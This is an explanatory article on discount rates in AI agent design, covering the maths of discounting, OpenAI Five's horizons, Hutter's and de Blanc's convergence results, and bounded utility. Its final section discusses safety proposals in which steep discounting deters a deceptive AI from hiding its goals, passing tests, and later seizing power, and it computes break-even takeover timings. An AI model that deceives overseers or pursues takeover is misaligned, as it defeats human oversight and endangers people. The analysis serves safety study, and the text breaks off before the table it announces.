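# Discount Rates in AI Agent Designs: Why They Are Used and What Side Effects They Bring

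## What is a discount rate, and how steep is 90 per cent per second?

Many AI agents are designed to make the sum of their rewards large. At each step, the agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number that the designers have arranged to be high when things go as they wish. In most designs, a reward counts for less the later it arrives. The discount rate is the share of its weight that a reward loses per unit of time. At 10 per cent a year, a reward due in a year counts nine-tenths as much as the same reward today.

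The idea comes from economics. According to *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, Paul Samuelson and Frank Ramsey invented discounted utility theory in the early twentieth century to account for preferences about when things happen, and Samuelson proposed a constant rate for simplicity. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards by trial and error, adopted the formula with its constant rate.

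Designers of AI agents discount for two reasons. An agent with no fixed end may have an infinite sum of rewards ahead of it, and then the instruction to make the sum large has no clear meaning. Giving later rewards weights that shrink fast enough keeps the sum finite. Some designers also hope that a steep rate will leave the agent no reason to make long plans. Rates of 90 per cent per second, and steeper ones, come up in writing on AI safety. They have side effects, all of which depend on the arithmetic of discounting. For example, such an agent might come to have a use for a time machine.

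### The sum and its weights

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes the general case. Time runs in steps. The agent's history is the record of every action, reward and observation so far, and a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each possible history. Given the probabilities of the environment's responses, every policy has an expected reward at each future step. The value of the policy is the weighted sum of those expected rewards, and the agent picks the policy with the highest value. This discounted sum is one example of a utility function, which is any rule that assigns a value to whole courses of events.

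Under exponential discounting, also called geometric, the weight shrinks by the same factor for every step of delay:

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the expected reward one step from now, r₂ the expected reward two steps from now, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away has a weight of 0.37. A constant factor is the standard choice, but weights can follow other curves, some of which lead an agent to abandon its own plans.

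A discount factor means little until one knows how long a step lasts. For an agent that takes n steps a second, a reward t seconds away has the weight γ^(nt), and two conversions follow:

discount rate per second = 1 − γ^n

half-life in seconds = ln 2 / (n × ln(1/γ))

With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a reward one second away has a weight of 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904, so the agent discounts at 9.6 per cent per second. The rate is slightly below 10 per cent because each step removes 1 per cent of the remaining weight, which is shrinking. The half-life, the delay after which a reward counts half as much, is 69 steps, or 6.9 seconds. If an engineer speeds the same agent up to a hundred steps a second without changing γ, the half-life drops to 0.69 seconds and the rate rises to 63 per cent per second.

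The formula γ = (1 − rate)^(1/n) converts a rate per second to a factor per step, where n is the number of steps per second. A rate of 90 per cent per second needs a factor of 0.79 at ten steps a second and 0.93 at thirty. A factor of 0.93 does not look extreme in a list of settings, so an engineer could easily choose a rate this steep without noticing.

People measure an agent's horizon in two ways. One is the effective horizon, which Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, defines as the delay beyond which all later rewards together carry no more than half of the total weight. For exponential discounting, the weights from step h onward add up to γ^h/(1−γ), and the whole series adds up to 1/(1−γ). Their ratio is γ^h, which reaches one half at the half-life, so the effective horizon equals the half-life. The two can differ for other discount curves.

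The other measure is 1/(1−γ), which Hutter calls the quasi-horizon. It is the total weight of the future divided by the weight of the present step. For γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps. When γ is close to 1, the half-life is about 69 per cent of the quasi-horizon, and about 37 per cent of the total weight lies beyond the quasi-horizon. Hutter estimates that an agent with γ = 0.95 cannot plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. Its half-life is 13.5 steps and its quasi-horizon is 20.

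### Three rates compared

| Discount rate | Half-life | Delay until a thousandth of the weight is left | Weight of a reward one minute away | Weight of a reward one day away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent a year | 6.6 years | 66 years | 0.9999998 | 0.9997 |
| 35 per cent an hour | 1.6 hours | 16 hours | 0.993 | 0.00003 |
| 90 per cent a second | 0.3 seconds | 3 seconds | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 10⁻⁸⁶⁴⁰⁰ |

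An agent that discounts at 10 per cent a year plans roughly as far ahead as a person does. At 35 per cent an hour, an agent can still have good reason to spend an afternoon on a task, but it gives almost no weight to tomorrow. At 90 per cent per second, a reward keeps a tenth of its weight after one second and a thousandth after three. A reward one minute away would have to be 10⁶⁰ times as large as a reward now to count equally. In a set-up like Lattimore and Hutter's, where every reward lies between 0 and 1, the agent would give up at most 10⁻⁶⁰ of a full reward now to get a full reward in a minute.

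### Half-lives in game-playing systems

Working systems have come fairly close to this rate. One example is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. Two teams of five play each match, which lasts about 45 minutes. To show how much further ahead its training reached than earlier work had, OpenAI (2018) converted the discount factors for its own system and three earlier papers into half-lives. The rates in the last column below follow from the half-lives, and the last row follows from the discount factor that Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) report for the later system in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*.

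| System | Half-life | Discount rate per second |
|---|---|---|
| Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) paper, longest setting | 0.5 seconds | about 75 per cent |
| Rainbow, a system for Atari games, longest setting | 4.4 seconds | about 15 per cent |
| *Observe and Look Further* | 46 seconds | 1.5 per cent |
| OpenAI Five in 2018, at the start of a training run | 46 seconds | 1.5 per cent |
| OpenAI Five in 2018, later in that run | 5 minutes | 0.23 per cent |
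| OpenAI Five, the 2019 system | 9.7 minutes | 0.12 per cent |

The 75 per cent in the top row is the closest of these figures to 90, and it belongs to the longest horizon in that paper. An ordinary-looking discount factor of 0.99 produces the same rate at about 140 steps a second. PPO, a training algorithm, does not require a half-life of half a second, since OpenAI Five learned with a scaled-up version of it and a longer half-life. OpenAI cited the short half-lives to show how modest earlier ambitions had been. None of the sources in this comparison presents a steep rate as a safety measure.

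*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports later figures for OpenAI Five as horizons rather than half-lives. It calculates the quasi-horizon in seconds by dividing the length of a step, 0.133 seconds, by 1−γ. The team lengthened this horizon from 60 seconds to 840 over the ten months of training that ended with the defeat of the Dota 2 world champions. A horizon of 840 seconds matches the discount factor in Raiman and Zhang's paper, 1 − 1/6300, and corresponds to a half-life of 9.7 minutes.

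The difference is large for anything that happens late in a game. A full game lasts about 20,000 of the agent's steps. At the start of the game, a victory on the last step has a weight of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ with the factor of 0.998 that OpenAI started from in 2018, and about 0.04 with the 2019 factor. The agent could still learn with the 2018 factor because OpenAI also rewarded it for kills, gold and other things that happen every few moments.

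To test whether a longer horizon helped, Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained at a horizon of 180 seconds and continued training copies of it at various horizons, keeping one at 180 as a baseline. The copies with longer horizons won more often, with diminishing gains, up to the longest horizons tested, 6 to 12 minutes. However, the longest horizons may have added little. A second system, trained from scratch, won over 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five after its horizon had risen only from 180 to 360 seconds, before the planned increase to 840.

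These figures describe the discounted sum of rewards that training pushes a system to increase, not how far ahead the trained system plans. Raiman and colleagues trained small networks to predict upcoming events from OpenAI Five's internal state and found signs of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead, much shorter than the discount's half-life of nearly ten minutes.

### Impatience, or the risk of an early end

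A later reward might count for less for two reasons. The agent or its designer may simply rank earlier rewards above later ones, which philosophers call pure time preference. Or every reward may count the same whenever it comes, and later ones get less weight only because something may happen before they arrive.

A constant risk of death leads to the same formula as geometric discounting. Suppose an agent survives each step with probability γ and does not discount any reward it lives to collect. The chance that it is still alive after t steps is γ^t, so its expected total reward is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, which is the discounted sum. Lattimore and Hutter mention this as a philosophical justification for geometric discounting. On this reading, the quasi-horizon, 1/(1−γ), is the number of steps the agent can expect to live, including the present one.

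Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, put the same point in terms of a hazard rate λ, the risk of termination per unit of time. If λ is known and constant, the chance of survival to time t is e^(−λt), and with time counted in steps, γ = e^(−λ). They regard this as a strong assumption, because using a single γ means treating the hazard as exactly known and unchanging. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) notes that a constant hazard is the only kind for which the chance of lasting another minute doesn't depend on how long the agent has already lasted.

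Reading a discount rate as the chance that the agent will stop running is plausible only for some rates. A 10 per cent chance per year that a machine breaks down or its owner switches it off is a believable estimate. At 90 per cent per second, the agent would have a one-in-ten chance of surviving each second and an average life of 0.43 seconds. No designer believes that about a working computer, so a rate that steep can only be a preference somebody built in.

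The formula is the same whether the discount rate represents an estimate of risk or a preference, but the distinction matters because an estimate of risk ought to change with the evidence, while a preference need not. If the agent's model of the world already includes the chance of an early end, discounting for that chance again counts the risk twice. An agent with the risk in its model can also make itself safer, which makes later rewards more likely and raises its expected total, whereas it cannot change the weights set by a fixed γ.

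One could therefore drop the explicit discount and represent all such risks in the model of the environment. Lattimore and Hutter find that approach elegant because it can represent far more complex preferences about timing than a list of weights can. In their account, the advantage of an explicit discount is that it gives whoever runs the agent direct control over how short-sighted it is.

### Why tiny weights can still decide a choice

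An agent that discounts at 90 per cent per second may still take into account what happens a minute from now, even though the weight on it is only 10⁻⁶⁰. Lattimore and Hutter point out that multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the order of the policies unchanged, because every policy's value grows or shrinks in the same proportion. This is why Hutter can put a factor of 1−γ in front of the discounted sum, so that the weights add up to one, without changing what the agent does.

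Suppose an agent that discounts at 90 per cent per second must choose now between a reward of 0.2 in sixty seconds and a reward of 1 in sixty-one. Their discounted values are 0.2 × 10⁻⁶⁰ and 0.1 × 10⁻⁶⁰, so it picks the earlier one. If it chose again after sixty seconds, the values would be 0.2 and 0.1, and it would still pick the earlier one. Waiting multiplies both values by 10⁶⁰, so the choice depends only on the sizes of the rewards and the one second between them.

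A reward's weight matters only relative to the weights of the other rewards at stake. If every available action brings the same rewards for the next fifty-nine seconds, a difference in the sixtieth decides the agent's choice, however small its weight. But if the action that leads to the better sixtieth second brings even a thousandth of a reward less now, the agent chooses the other one.

All this holds for exact arithmetic. Many learning systems store their values as 32-bit numbers, and in that format 10⁻⁶⁰ rounds to zero.

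## Why does discounting make expected utility finite, and when does it fail to?

An agent that runs for a known number of steps can add up its rewards without discounting them, but this can fail when the run has no set end. Suppose one policy earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, and another earns 0.5. The first is plainly better, but both totals are infinite, so an agent that maximizes total reward has no reason to prefer either. *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (He and Cevher, 2023) gives the example of a process that keeps cycling through the same states and earning the same rewards, so its total may be infinite without a discount. If rewards instead alternate between 1 and −1, the running total switches between 1 and 0 forever and never settles on a value.

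An agent could choose between 1 and 0.5 by comparing the average reward per step, but a long-run average ignores the rewards in any finite stretch of time. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an agent that follows an arbitrary policy for its first k steps and then the best policy. In simple environments, its long-run average equals that of an agent that followed the best policy from the start, however large k is. An agent that maximises this average therefore has no reason to adopt the best policy today rather than in a million years.

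### The agent that never collects

In his 2006 paper, Hutter gives an example in which an agent that postpones forever receives no reward. At each step the agent can wait or collect. Waiting gives no reward. The first time the agent collects, at step k, it receives a reward of (k−1)/k, and nothing afterward. The reward is 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10, and 0.99 at step 100.

An agent with a lifetime of m steps does best to collect its single payment at step m, the last. As m goes to infinity, the best policy becomes waiting forever, which earns nothing, although the agent could have had a payment as close to 1 as it liked. Using the long-run average does not help either, because a single payment averages to zero over infinite time, no matter when the agent collects it.

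Looking only a few steps ahead does not solve the problem. Suppose the agent plans over just the current step and the next one. At step 10 it compares 0.9 now with 0.909 at step 11, and waits. At step 11 it compares 0.909 now with 0.917 at step 12, and waits again. Because it plans at every step to collect the reward at the next one, it never collects it.

In Hutter's second example, an agent can take l days of holiday after any √l consecutive days of work. Each day of holiday brings a reward of 1, and work brings none. With a lifetime of 110 days, the agent should work for 10 days and then rest for 100. Shorter spells are worse, since repeatedly working for two days and resting for four brings a reward on only two-thirds of the days. The best first spell of work gets longer as the lifetime does, so an agent that plans for an infinite lifetime works forever and gets no reward.

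### How a factor below 1 makes the sum finite

Suppose that no reward is larger than R, and that the discount factor γ is below 1. Then

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ≤ R(1 + γ + γ² + …) = R/(1−γ)

The series 1 + γ + γ² + … has a finite sum S. Multiplying the series by γ removes its first term, so γS = S − 1 and S = 1/(1−γ). *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods* (2026) uses this bound to prove that every policy has a well-defined value. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, no course of events is worth more than 100, so the average over possible courses can't exceed 100 either. The policy that earns 1 at every step is worth 100 and the policy that earns 0.5 is worth 50, so discounting lets the agent rank them.

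Discounting also makes Hutter's waiting agent eventually collect its reward. Waiting from step k to step k+1 raises the reward from (k−1)/k to k/(k+1) but discounts it by another factor of γ, so waiting is worthwhile only while k is below 1/√(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, the agent waits until step 10, when collecting immediately and waiting one more step are equally good, and receives about 0.9. With γ = 0.9999, it waits until about step 100 and receives about 0.99. A γ closer to 1 leads to a larger reward, but the wait grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and at γ = 1 the agent again waits forever.

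A finite value for every policy does not yet guarantee that a best policy exists, or that anyone could find it. The standard proof covers Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The value V(s) of a state s is the largest discounted sum that the agent can expect from there, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = the maximum, over all actions a, of [reward for a in s + γ × expected V of the next state]

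V appears on both sides of the equation, so we can't read off its value directly, but we can improve a guess by putting it into the right-hand side and using the result as the next guess. For a single state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, with γ = 0.9, the equation is V = 1 + 0.9V and the true value is 10. Starting from 0, the next guesses are 1, 1.9, 2.71 and 3.44. The errors are 10, 9, 8.1, 7.29 and 6.56, so each round reduces the error to nine-tenths of its previous size. With γ = 1, the equation becomes V = 1 + V, which has no solution, and the guesses grow without limit.

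The same shrinkage occurs with any number of states. Suppose two guesses differ by at most d in any state. After one round, the immediate rewards for each action are the same under both guesses and cancel, leaving γ times the difference between expected values. That difference is at most d, because averaging cannot increase the largest difference. Picking the best action cannot increase it either, because two maxima never differ by more than the largest difference between the things compared. The new guesses therefore differ by at most γd. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Blackwell established this result in 1965. It implies that the Bellman equation has exactly one bounded solution and that the error after k rounds is at most γᵏ times the initial error. If the set of actions is finite, some policy achieves the optimal values and can choose its action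 from the present state alone. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that, if the set of states is also finite, one such policy is best from every starting state and needs no randomness.

The number of rounds depends heavily on γ. Cutting the error to a tenth takes about 22 rounds at γ = 0.9 and about 229 at γ = 0.99. It would take about 14,500 at γ = 1 − 1/6300, the factor OpenAI Five used in 2019, although OpenAI trained that system by a different method. A designer short of computing time might therefore be tempted to discount more steeply.

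However, other methods avoid most of this extra computation. One of them, policy iteration, calculates the exact value of a policy, improves the policy wherever another action looks better, and repeats. According to the survey for economists, it typically finishes in 5 to 10 rounds whatever the value of γ. In a model of economic growth with 1,000 states and a factor of 0.96, repeated guessing took 567 rounds and 31 seconds, while policy iteration took 11 rounds and less than a second. But each round of policy iteration takes more computation, and the method requires a full model of the environment, which a system that learns by trial and error doesn't have.

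If rewards have an upper limit, any constant discount factor below 1 makes their sum finite. For example, an agent that receives a reward of at most 1 each second and discounts at 10 per cent a year can have a total of at most about 300 million. The agent can compare policies using totals that large just as well as it could using the totals below 2 that a rate of 90 per cent per second would produce. A rate that steep therefore needs a justification other than convergence.

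### Hutter's search for a horizon without an arbitrary number

The freedom to choose any γ below 1 is convenient for an engineer with a particular task, but Hutter saw it as a defect. He wanted to define mathematically an ideal agent that could handle every task, with no settings for a designer to adjust. His model, AIXI, considers every environment that a computer program could generate, weights each by a probability, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No real computer could run it, because the calculation never finishes.

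AIXI takes its probabilities from the Solomonoff prior, Ray Solomonoff's rule for assigning probabilities before any evidence is available. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, explains it with a general-purpose computer running a program made of random bits, each chosen by a fair coin flip. The prior probability of a sequence of data is the chance that the computer's output begins with that sequence. A given 20-bit program has a chance of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, of coming up, so patterns with short programs are more probable than patterns that only long programs produce. Every computable pattern gets some probability. In AIXI, the programs are environments that take in the agent's actions and return observations and rewards.

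Hutter considers the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice remaining in the model. He grants that a geometric discount makes AIXI's expected reward converge as long as rewards are bounded, for instance between 0 and 1. But it introduces a quasi-horizon, 1/(1−γ), which the theory does not determine. He writes, "Every damping introduces a time scale". For the same reason, he had already written in the 2000 paper that exponential discounting "is no real solution".

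Hutter objects that a fixed γ limits what an agent can do, because for every horizon, some task needs a longer one. He notes that looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too little for chess. He also cites results on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. For any γ below 1, even an agent that reasons perfectly can settle on an inferior machine forever, because trying the others means giving up reward now for a later benefit that is weighted less. Letting γ approach 1 lengthens the horizon but can bring back the problem of an agent that never collects its reward. Hutter concludes that one has to fix γ in advance, and asks how to choose it.

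In 2003 Hutter considered several substitutes, including a fixed lifetime and weights that fall as a power of time. He favoured giving step k the weight 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the number k. These weights have a finite sum, but they shrink so slowly that the agent's horizon grows faster than any computable function of its age. Hutter thought the choice of horizon might hardly matter as long as it was very long and simple to describe, or might turn out to be a central problem for planning in any AI system.

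More recent work on universal agents often doesn't fix the discount factor γ. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe an agent related to AIXI that predicts its own future rewards without modelling the environment. They assume rewards between 0 and 1, and their main results allow any γ between 0 and 1. They rescale the discounted sum by 1−γ, as Hutter does, and cut it off after H steps, which lowers the value by at most γᴴ. With γ = 0.99, counting only the next 688 steps lowers the value by no more than a thousandth of the largest possible value.

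### Rewards that grow

The bound R/(1−γ) requires a largest possible reward R. Rewards might instead start at 1 and grow by a factor of g at every step, for example if an agent's reward is the size of an investment fund. The reward after t steps is then gᵗ, its weight is γᵗ, and their product is (γg)ᵗ. The discounted sum is finite only if γg is below 1.

If rewards grow by 1 per cent per step and the discount factor γ is 0.995, each discounted reward is about half a per cent larger than the one before, because 0.995 × 1.01 = 1.00495. The discounted reward at step 1,000 is about 140 times the initial reward, and the sum over all steps is infinite. With γ = 0.99, the product is 0.9999 and the sum is 10,000 times the initial reward. With γ = 0.98, the sum is about 98 times the initial reward. The sum is finite only if the weight on future rewards halves faster than the rewards double. At 1 per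 cent growth, rewards double in about 70 steps, while a discount factor of 0.995 takes about 138 steps to halve the weight.

Rewards can also increase without limit and still have a finite discounted sum. If they rise by a fixed amount each step, the sum is finite for every γ below 1. For rewards of 1, 2, 3 and so on, it is 1/(1−γ)². But if rewards grow at each step by a factor that itself increases without limit, as 2 to the power t² does, the sum diverges for every γ above zero.

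Economists often work with unbounded rewards and have adapted Blackwell's argument to handle them. The original argument measures the distance between two guesses by their largest difference in any state. When rewards have no limit across states, that difference can be infinite, and multiplying it by a discount factor such as 0.9 leaves it infinite. *Unbounded Markov Dynamic Programming with Weighted Supremum Norm Perov Contractions* (2023) describes a common fix, which is to divide the values by a function that grows along with them.

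The survey for economists requires that rewards never exceed a fixed multiple of the yardstick and that the yardstick grow, on average, by no more than a factor g per step, with γg below 1. Each round then shrinks the error, measured against the yardstick, by a factor of γg instead of γ. *Dynamic Optimal Choice When Rewards are Unbounded Below* (2019) obtains the same kind of rate even in problems where rewards can fall without limit. The logarithm of a household's consumption, a standard measure of its welfare, is one such reward because it goes to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero.

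If rewards grow over time, their discounted sum converges only when the discount rate is above a minimum that depends on how fast they grow. Rewards that grow by 3 per cent a year require a rate above 2.9 per cent a year. Only rewards that grew tenfold every second would require 90 per cent per second.

### Why no discount rate works for unlimited rewards

In these examples, the designer knows how fast rewards can grow. An agent like AIXI is built for an unknown environment and assigns some probability to every computable one. Peter de Blanc proved that if such an agent's utility function is unbounded, its expected utilities are usually undefined.

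Expected utility can fail to converge because a short program can specify an enormous number. Suppose a hypothesis says that the next action will bring a utility of 10 to the power of ten billion. This number has about ten billion digits, but a program needs only a few symbols to specify it. If adding this reward to an otherwise ordinary environment takes 200 bits, it reduces the probability by a factor of 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. The probability times the utility still has almost ten billion digits. A slightly longer program can specify a far larger utility, and there is no limit to how far this can continue. Expected utility is a sum over all such hypotheses, and its terms do not shrink toward zero.

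De Blanc (2007) proves this in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*. An agent puts a number into an unknown environment, gets a number back, and assigns a utility to that output. It has already tried some inputs and is considering a new one. Its hypotheses include every computable function (one a program could calculate) that fits what it has seen, and each one's probability has a positive, computable lower bound. The utility function is unbounded, and either it is computable or its absolute value stays above some unbounded computable function.

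The proof has four steps:

1. Number all programs. Let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs gives for the new input, ignoring those that never finish.
2. Show that B outgrows every computable function f, in the sense that B(n) is larger than f(n) for infinitely many n. If it were not, one could write a program that finds its own number in the list and prints something larger than B allows for that number, which is a contradiction.
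3. For each n, construct a hypothesis that agrees with everything the agent has seen so far and, for the new input, returns an outcome whose utility is at least B(n) in size.
4. Compare sizes. One divided by the guaranteed minimum probability of these hypotheses is bounded by a computable function of n, so B(n) exceeds it infinitely often. For infinitely many hypotheses, the probability times the size of the utility is therefore at least 1.

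A sum with infinitely many terms of size 1 or more cannot converge. The evidence so far doesn't make the sum converge, because the hypotheses built in step 3 fit that evidence perfectly. Since bounded utilities always have a finite average, de Blanc concludes that a computable utility function gives convergent expected utilities exactly when it is bounded.

This setting has a single question and answer and no passage of time. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts and observes forever and assigns a utility to its whole sequence of observations. Suppose that, given the agent's past, utility is still unbounded above, and that a program can find observations that guarantee a utility above any given number. Then the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If the same conditions hold for arbitrarily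 low utilities, it is either minus infinity or undefined. If both sets of conditions hold, it is undefined.

A discounted sum of rewards is one such utility function, because the rewards are part of what the agent observes. Discounting doesn't exempt it, even at γ = 0, the steepest possible discount, where the agent cares only about the very next reward. If that reward can be any whole number, some possible environments give 10 to the power of ten billion right away, others give far more, and the expected value of the next reward diverges. Discounting can't prevent this because it only affects the sum over time, and the divergence comes from the sum over possible environments at a single moment.

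The theorem does not apply to a machine that stores rewards in a fixed number format. In the usual 32-bit floating-point format, for example, the largest number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so rewards are bounded and any γ below 1 gives finite values. The same is true of Hutter's version of AIXI, where rewards lie between 0 and 1. The theorem applies to designs where utility measures something without a limit, such as the number of happy people in a universe of unknown size, provided that the agent judges that quantity by its observations.

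De Blanc considers this proviso, that utility depends on the agent's observations, the most questionable assumption in his paper, because it is like supposing that a person cares about seeing their family rather than about the family itself. He lists dropping it as one way to avoid the problem, though a utility function that depends directly on the world may or may not have finite expected values. Another way is to exclude some computable environments. A third is to choose a utility function that no program can calculate. For instance, an agent could value a sequence of observations by the length of the shortest program that generates it. This utility has no upper limit, but high values require long programs, which are improbable. He suggests that the simplest approach may be to use a bounded utility function.

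### The dispute over bounding utility

Critics of that last suggestion object that mathematical convenience is a bad reason to choose an agent's values. If human values have no upper limit, an agent with a bounded utility function does not share them. These critics argue for finding mathematics that can handle unbounded values, because bounding utility could mean giving up an unlimited amount of good to make a sum converge.

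Bounding an agent's utility changes which gambles it accepts. Suppose the utility is T/(T + 1,000), where T is the total amount of some good, such as years of happy life. This utility rises with T but never reaches 1. A million years gives a utility of 0.999, and a billion years gives 0.999999. An agent that has secured a million years would therefore turn down a gamble for a billion if the chance of losing everything was more than about one in a thousand. An agent whose utility is simply T would accept the same gamble even with a 99.8 per cent chance of losing everything.

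Many people would find both agents alarming, and supporters of a bound point to the second. An agent with unbounded utility can give up anything it has for a sufficiently large prize, however improbable. A stranger could get its wallet just by promising a large enough reward. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, and de Blanc's proofs describe what happens when an agent takes all such promises into account at once. Supporters also doubt the premise that human values are unbounded. People don't behave as if the difference between 10¹⁰⁰ and 10²⁰⁰ happy lives mattered more than everything else put together, though this may reflect a failure of imagination more than their values.

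The critics have a stronger case against one kind of bound, which some designers have proposed: making the sum finite by ending the agent's plans at a fixed date, perhaps a thousand years ahead. This leaves the agent no direct reason to care about anything after that date. But a bounded utility function need not favour early events. The formula T/(T + 1,000), where T is the total number of happy years, counts a happy year in the distant future exactly as much as one today.

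What matters about a bounded utility function is how quickly additional good loses importance, which de Blanc's theorems leave open. The height of the bound is irrelevant, since rescaling the function changes none of the agent's choices. The theorems do imply that an agent with unbounded utility cannot combine a Solomonoff-like prior, a computable utility function over its observations, and choice by expected utility.

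### Why a best policy can still be missing

Bounding utility guarantees finite expected utilities, but the agent may still be unable to rank some policies. Suppose T is an undiscounted total over endless time. A policy that earns 1 at every step and one that earns 0.5 both have an infinite T, so under T/(T + 1,000) both approach a utility of 1 and are still tied.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, work out what else a utility function needs. They replace AIXI's discounted sum of rewards with a utility function over whole histories, partly because an agent that maximises an external reward signal might seek power at its creators' expense. They then have to deal with hypotheses that describe only the beginning of a history, which the Solomonoff prior includes because some programs stop producing output.

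Such a hypothesis could mean that the agent dies at that point, in which case the utility function must also assign values to histories that end. It could also leave the rest of the history open. Wyeth and Hutter show that one can then value a policy by the worst continuation. When rewards are never negative and can be zero, the discounted sum is the same under both readings, because the worst continuation is zero reward forever.

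When every reward is positive, an agent's choice of policy can depend on whether its designers interpret a program that stops as death or as a hypothesis with nothing more to predict. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky action is equally likely to give a reward of 2 or end the interaction. Rewards at successive steps are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so always taking the safe action is worth 1. If the end means death, always taking the risky action is worth only 2/3. If it means that the hypothesis has nothing more to predict, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 at every step, and always taking the risky action is worth 4/3.

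Their other requirement is continuity. After the first n steps of an infinite history, a range of utilities is still possible, depending on what happens next. The utility function is continuous if, for every history, this range narrows to the history's actual utility as n grows. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of Hutter's 2006 waiting agent, which has no discounting and receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t for first taking a certain action at step t. Its utility is bounded, since it is always below 1, but it is not continuous. However long the agent has waited, it could still receive almost 1, while waiting forever is worth 0, so the range never narrows to 0. No policy is best, because any policy that collects the reward at some step would do better by collecting it one step later, and a policy that never collects it gets 0.

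A discounted sum of bounded rewards is a continuous utility function. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the rewards after the first n steps add at most γⁿ/(1−γ) to the sum, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The same argument works for any weights with a finite sum. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists for every continuous utility function.

Continuity also brings back the time scale Hutter had hoped to avoid. AIXI's actions and observations come from finite sets, so if its utility function is continuous, a standard theorem implies that for any tolerance, such as a thousandth, there is a step after which nothing that happens can change the utility by more than that. The same step works for every history. An agent that gives equal importance to all times cannot meet this condition unless its rewards never differ.

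A designer who rejects any such horizon could settle for a policy that comes close to the best. The waiting agent, for example, earns 0.999 by collecting at step 1,000 and 0.999999 by collecting at step 1,000,000. But the designer then has to decide how close is enough, and that decision determines the shortest time the agent must wait.

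## Why do some safety proposals want an agent to care only about the near future?

If rewards have an upper limit, a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, or even far less, is enough to keep an agent's expected utility finite. People who propose much higher rates, such as 35 per cent an hour, do so for safety. They worry that a capable agent with the wrong goals would hide those goals, win people's trust, and later seize so much power that nobody could stop it. This plan requires the agent to give up some reward now for more later, which a sufficiently impatient agent should refuse to do.

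In the forum post *Can time preferences make AI safe?*, a deceptive agent first needs time, until t₁, to think of a strategy. It then deceives people, giving up utility in the present and near future, until the strategy pays off at a later time t₂. People probably discover its real goals only around t₂. An agent that gives no weight to utility at t₂ therefore has no reason to start deceiving people.

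Another post, *Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas*, explains why patience also makes safety tests less informative. In its example, designers give an AI that only wants to make paperclips a chance to steal resources and make 10 extra ones. Their precautions should prevent the theft, and the AI doesn't attempt it. The designers learn little from this, because the AI has a reason to behave even if the precautions don't work. Stealing would get it switched off, while behaving will earn the designers' trust and let it convert the Earth into 6 × 10²⁷ paperclips next week.

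### The break-even rule

Suppose an agent can have a payoff now, or one G times as large after a delay T. If its half-life is h, the delayed payoff has a weight of 2^(−T/h), so the agent waits only if

G × 2^(−T/h) > 1, which means T < h × log₂ G

Each half-life of delay halves the value of a later payoff, so a payoff G times as large as an immediate one is worth waiting for only if it takes less than log₂ G half-lives. For a payoff a thousand times as large, that limit is about 10 half-lives. If the plan might fail, the agent multiplies G by the chance of success, so a one-in-a-thousand chance shortens the limit by about 10 half-lives.

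One informal proposal uses this reasoning to argue for testing prototypes with very short half-lives. A paperclip maker of this kind wouldn't make even a ten-minute phone call to start a scheme that took half a year. The proposal estimates the gain from taking over the world at about 10³⁰, based on the mass of the Earth in grams plus a couple of orders of magnitude for the benefit of being left undisturbed. Since 10³⁰ is close to 2¹⁰⁰, takeover isn't worthwhile if the fastest scheme needs more than 100 half-lives. That limit is 100 seconds with a half-life of one second, or 30 seconds with a discount rate of 90 per cent per second.

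*Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas* proposes a discount rate of 35 per cent an hour. A takeover that yields 6 × 10²⁷ paperclips in a week, or 168 hours, is then worth only 6 × 10²⁷ × 0.65¹⁶⁸, or 0.00022 paperclips now. The AI prefers 10 paperclips now, so it steals the resources to make them and reveals that its goals are wrong. The designers also find out whether their precautions work, because the AI has a reason to test them.

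These numbers make the margin look wider than it is. The takeover is worth 6 × 10²⁶ times as much as the theft, or about 89 doublings. At a discount rate of 35 per cent an hour, value halves every 1.6 hours, so the two are worth the same when the takeover is 143 hours away, about a day less than the post assumes. If the AI could take over in five days, the takeover would be worth about 210,000 paperclips now, and the AI would leave the resources alone and wait.

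The post's answer is to raise the discount rate if a faster takeover seems possible. Deterring a takeover that takes an hour requires a half-life below about 40 seconds. Deterring one that takes a minute requires a half-life below 0.67 seconds, or a discount rate above 64 per cent per second. The table gives the longest delay an agent would accept for prizes of three sizes.

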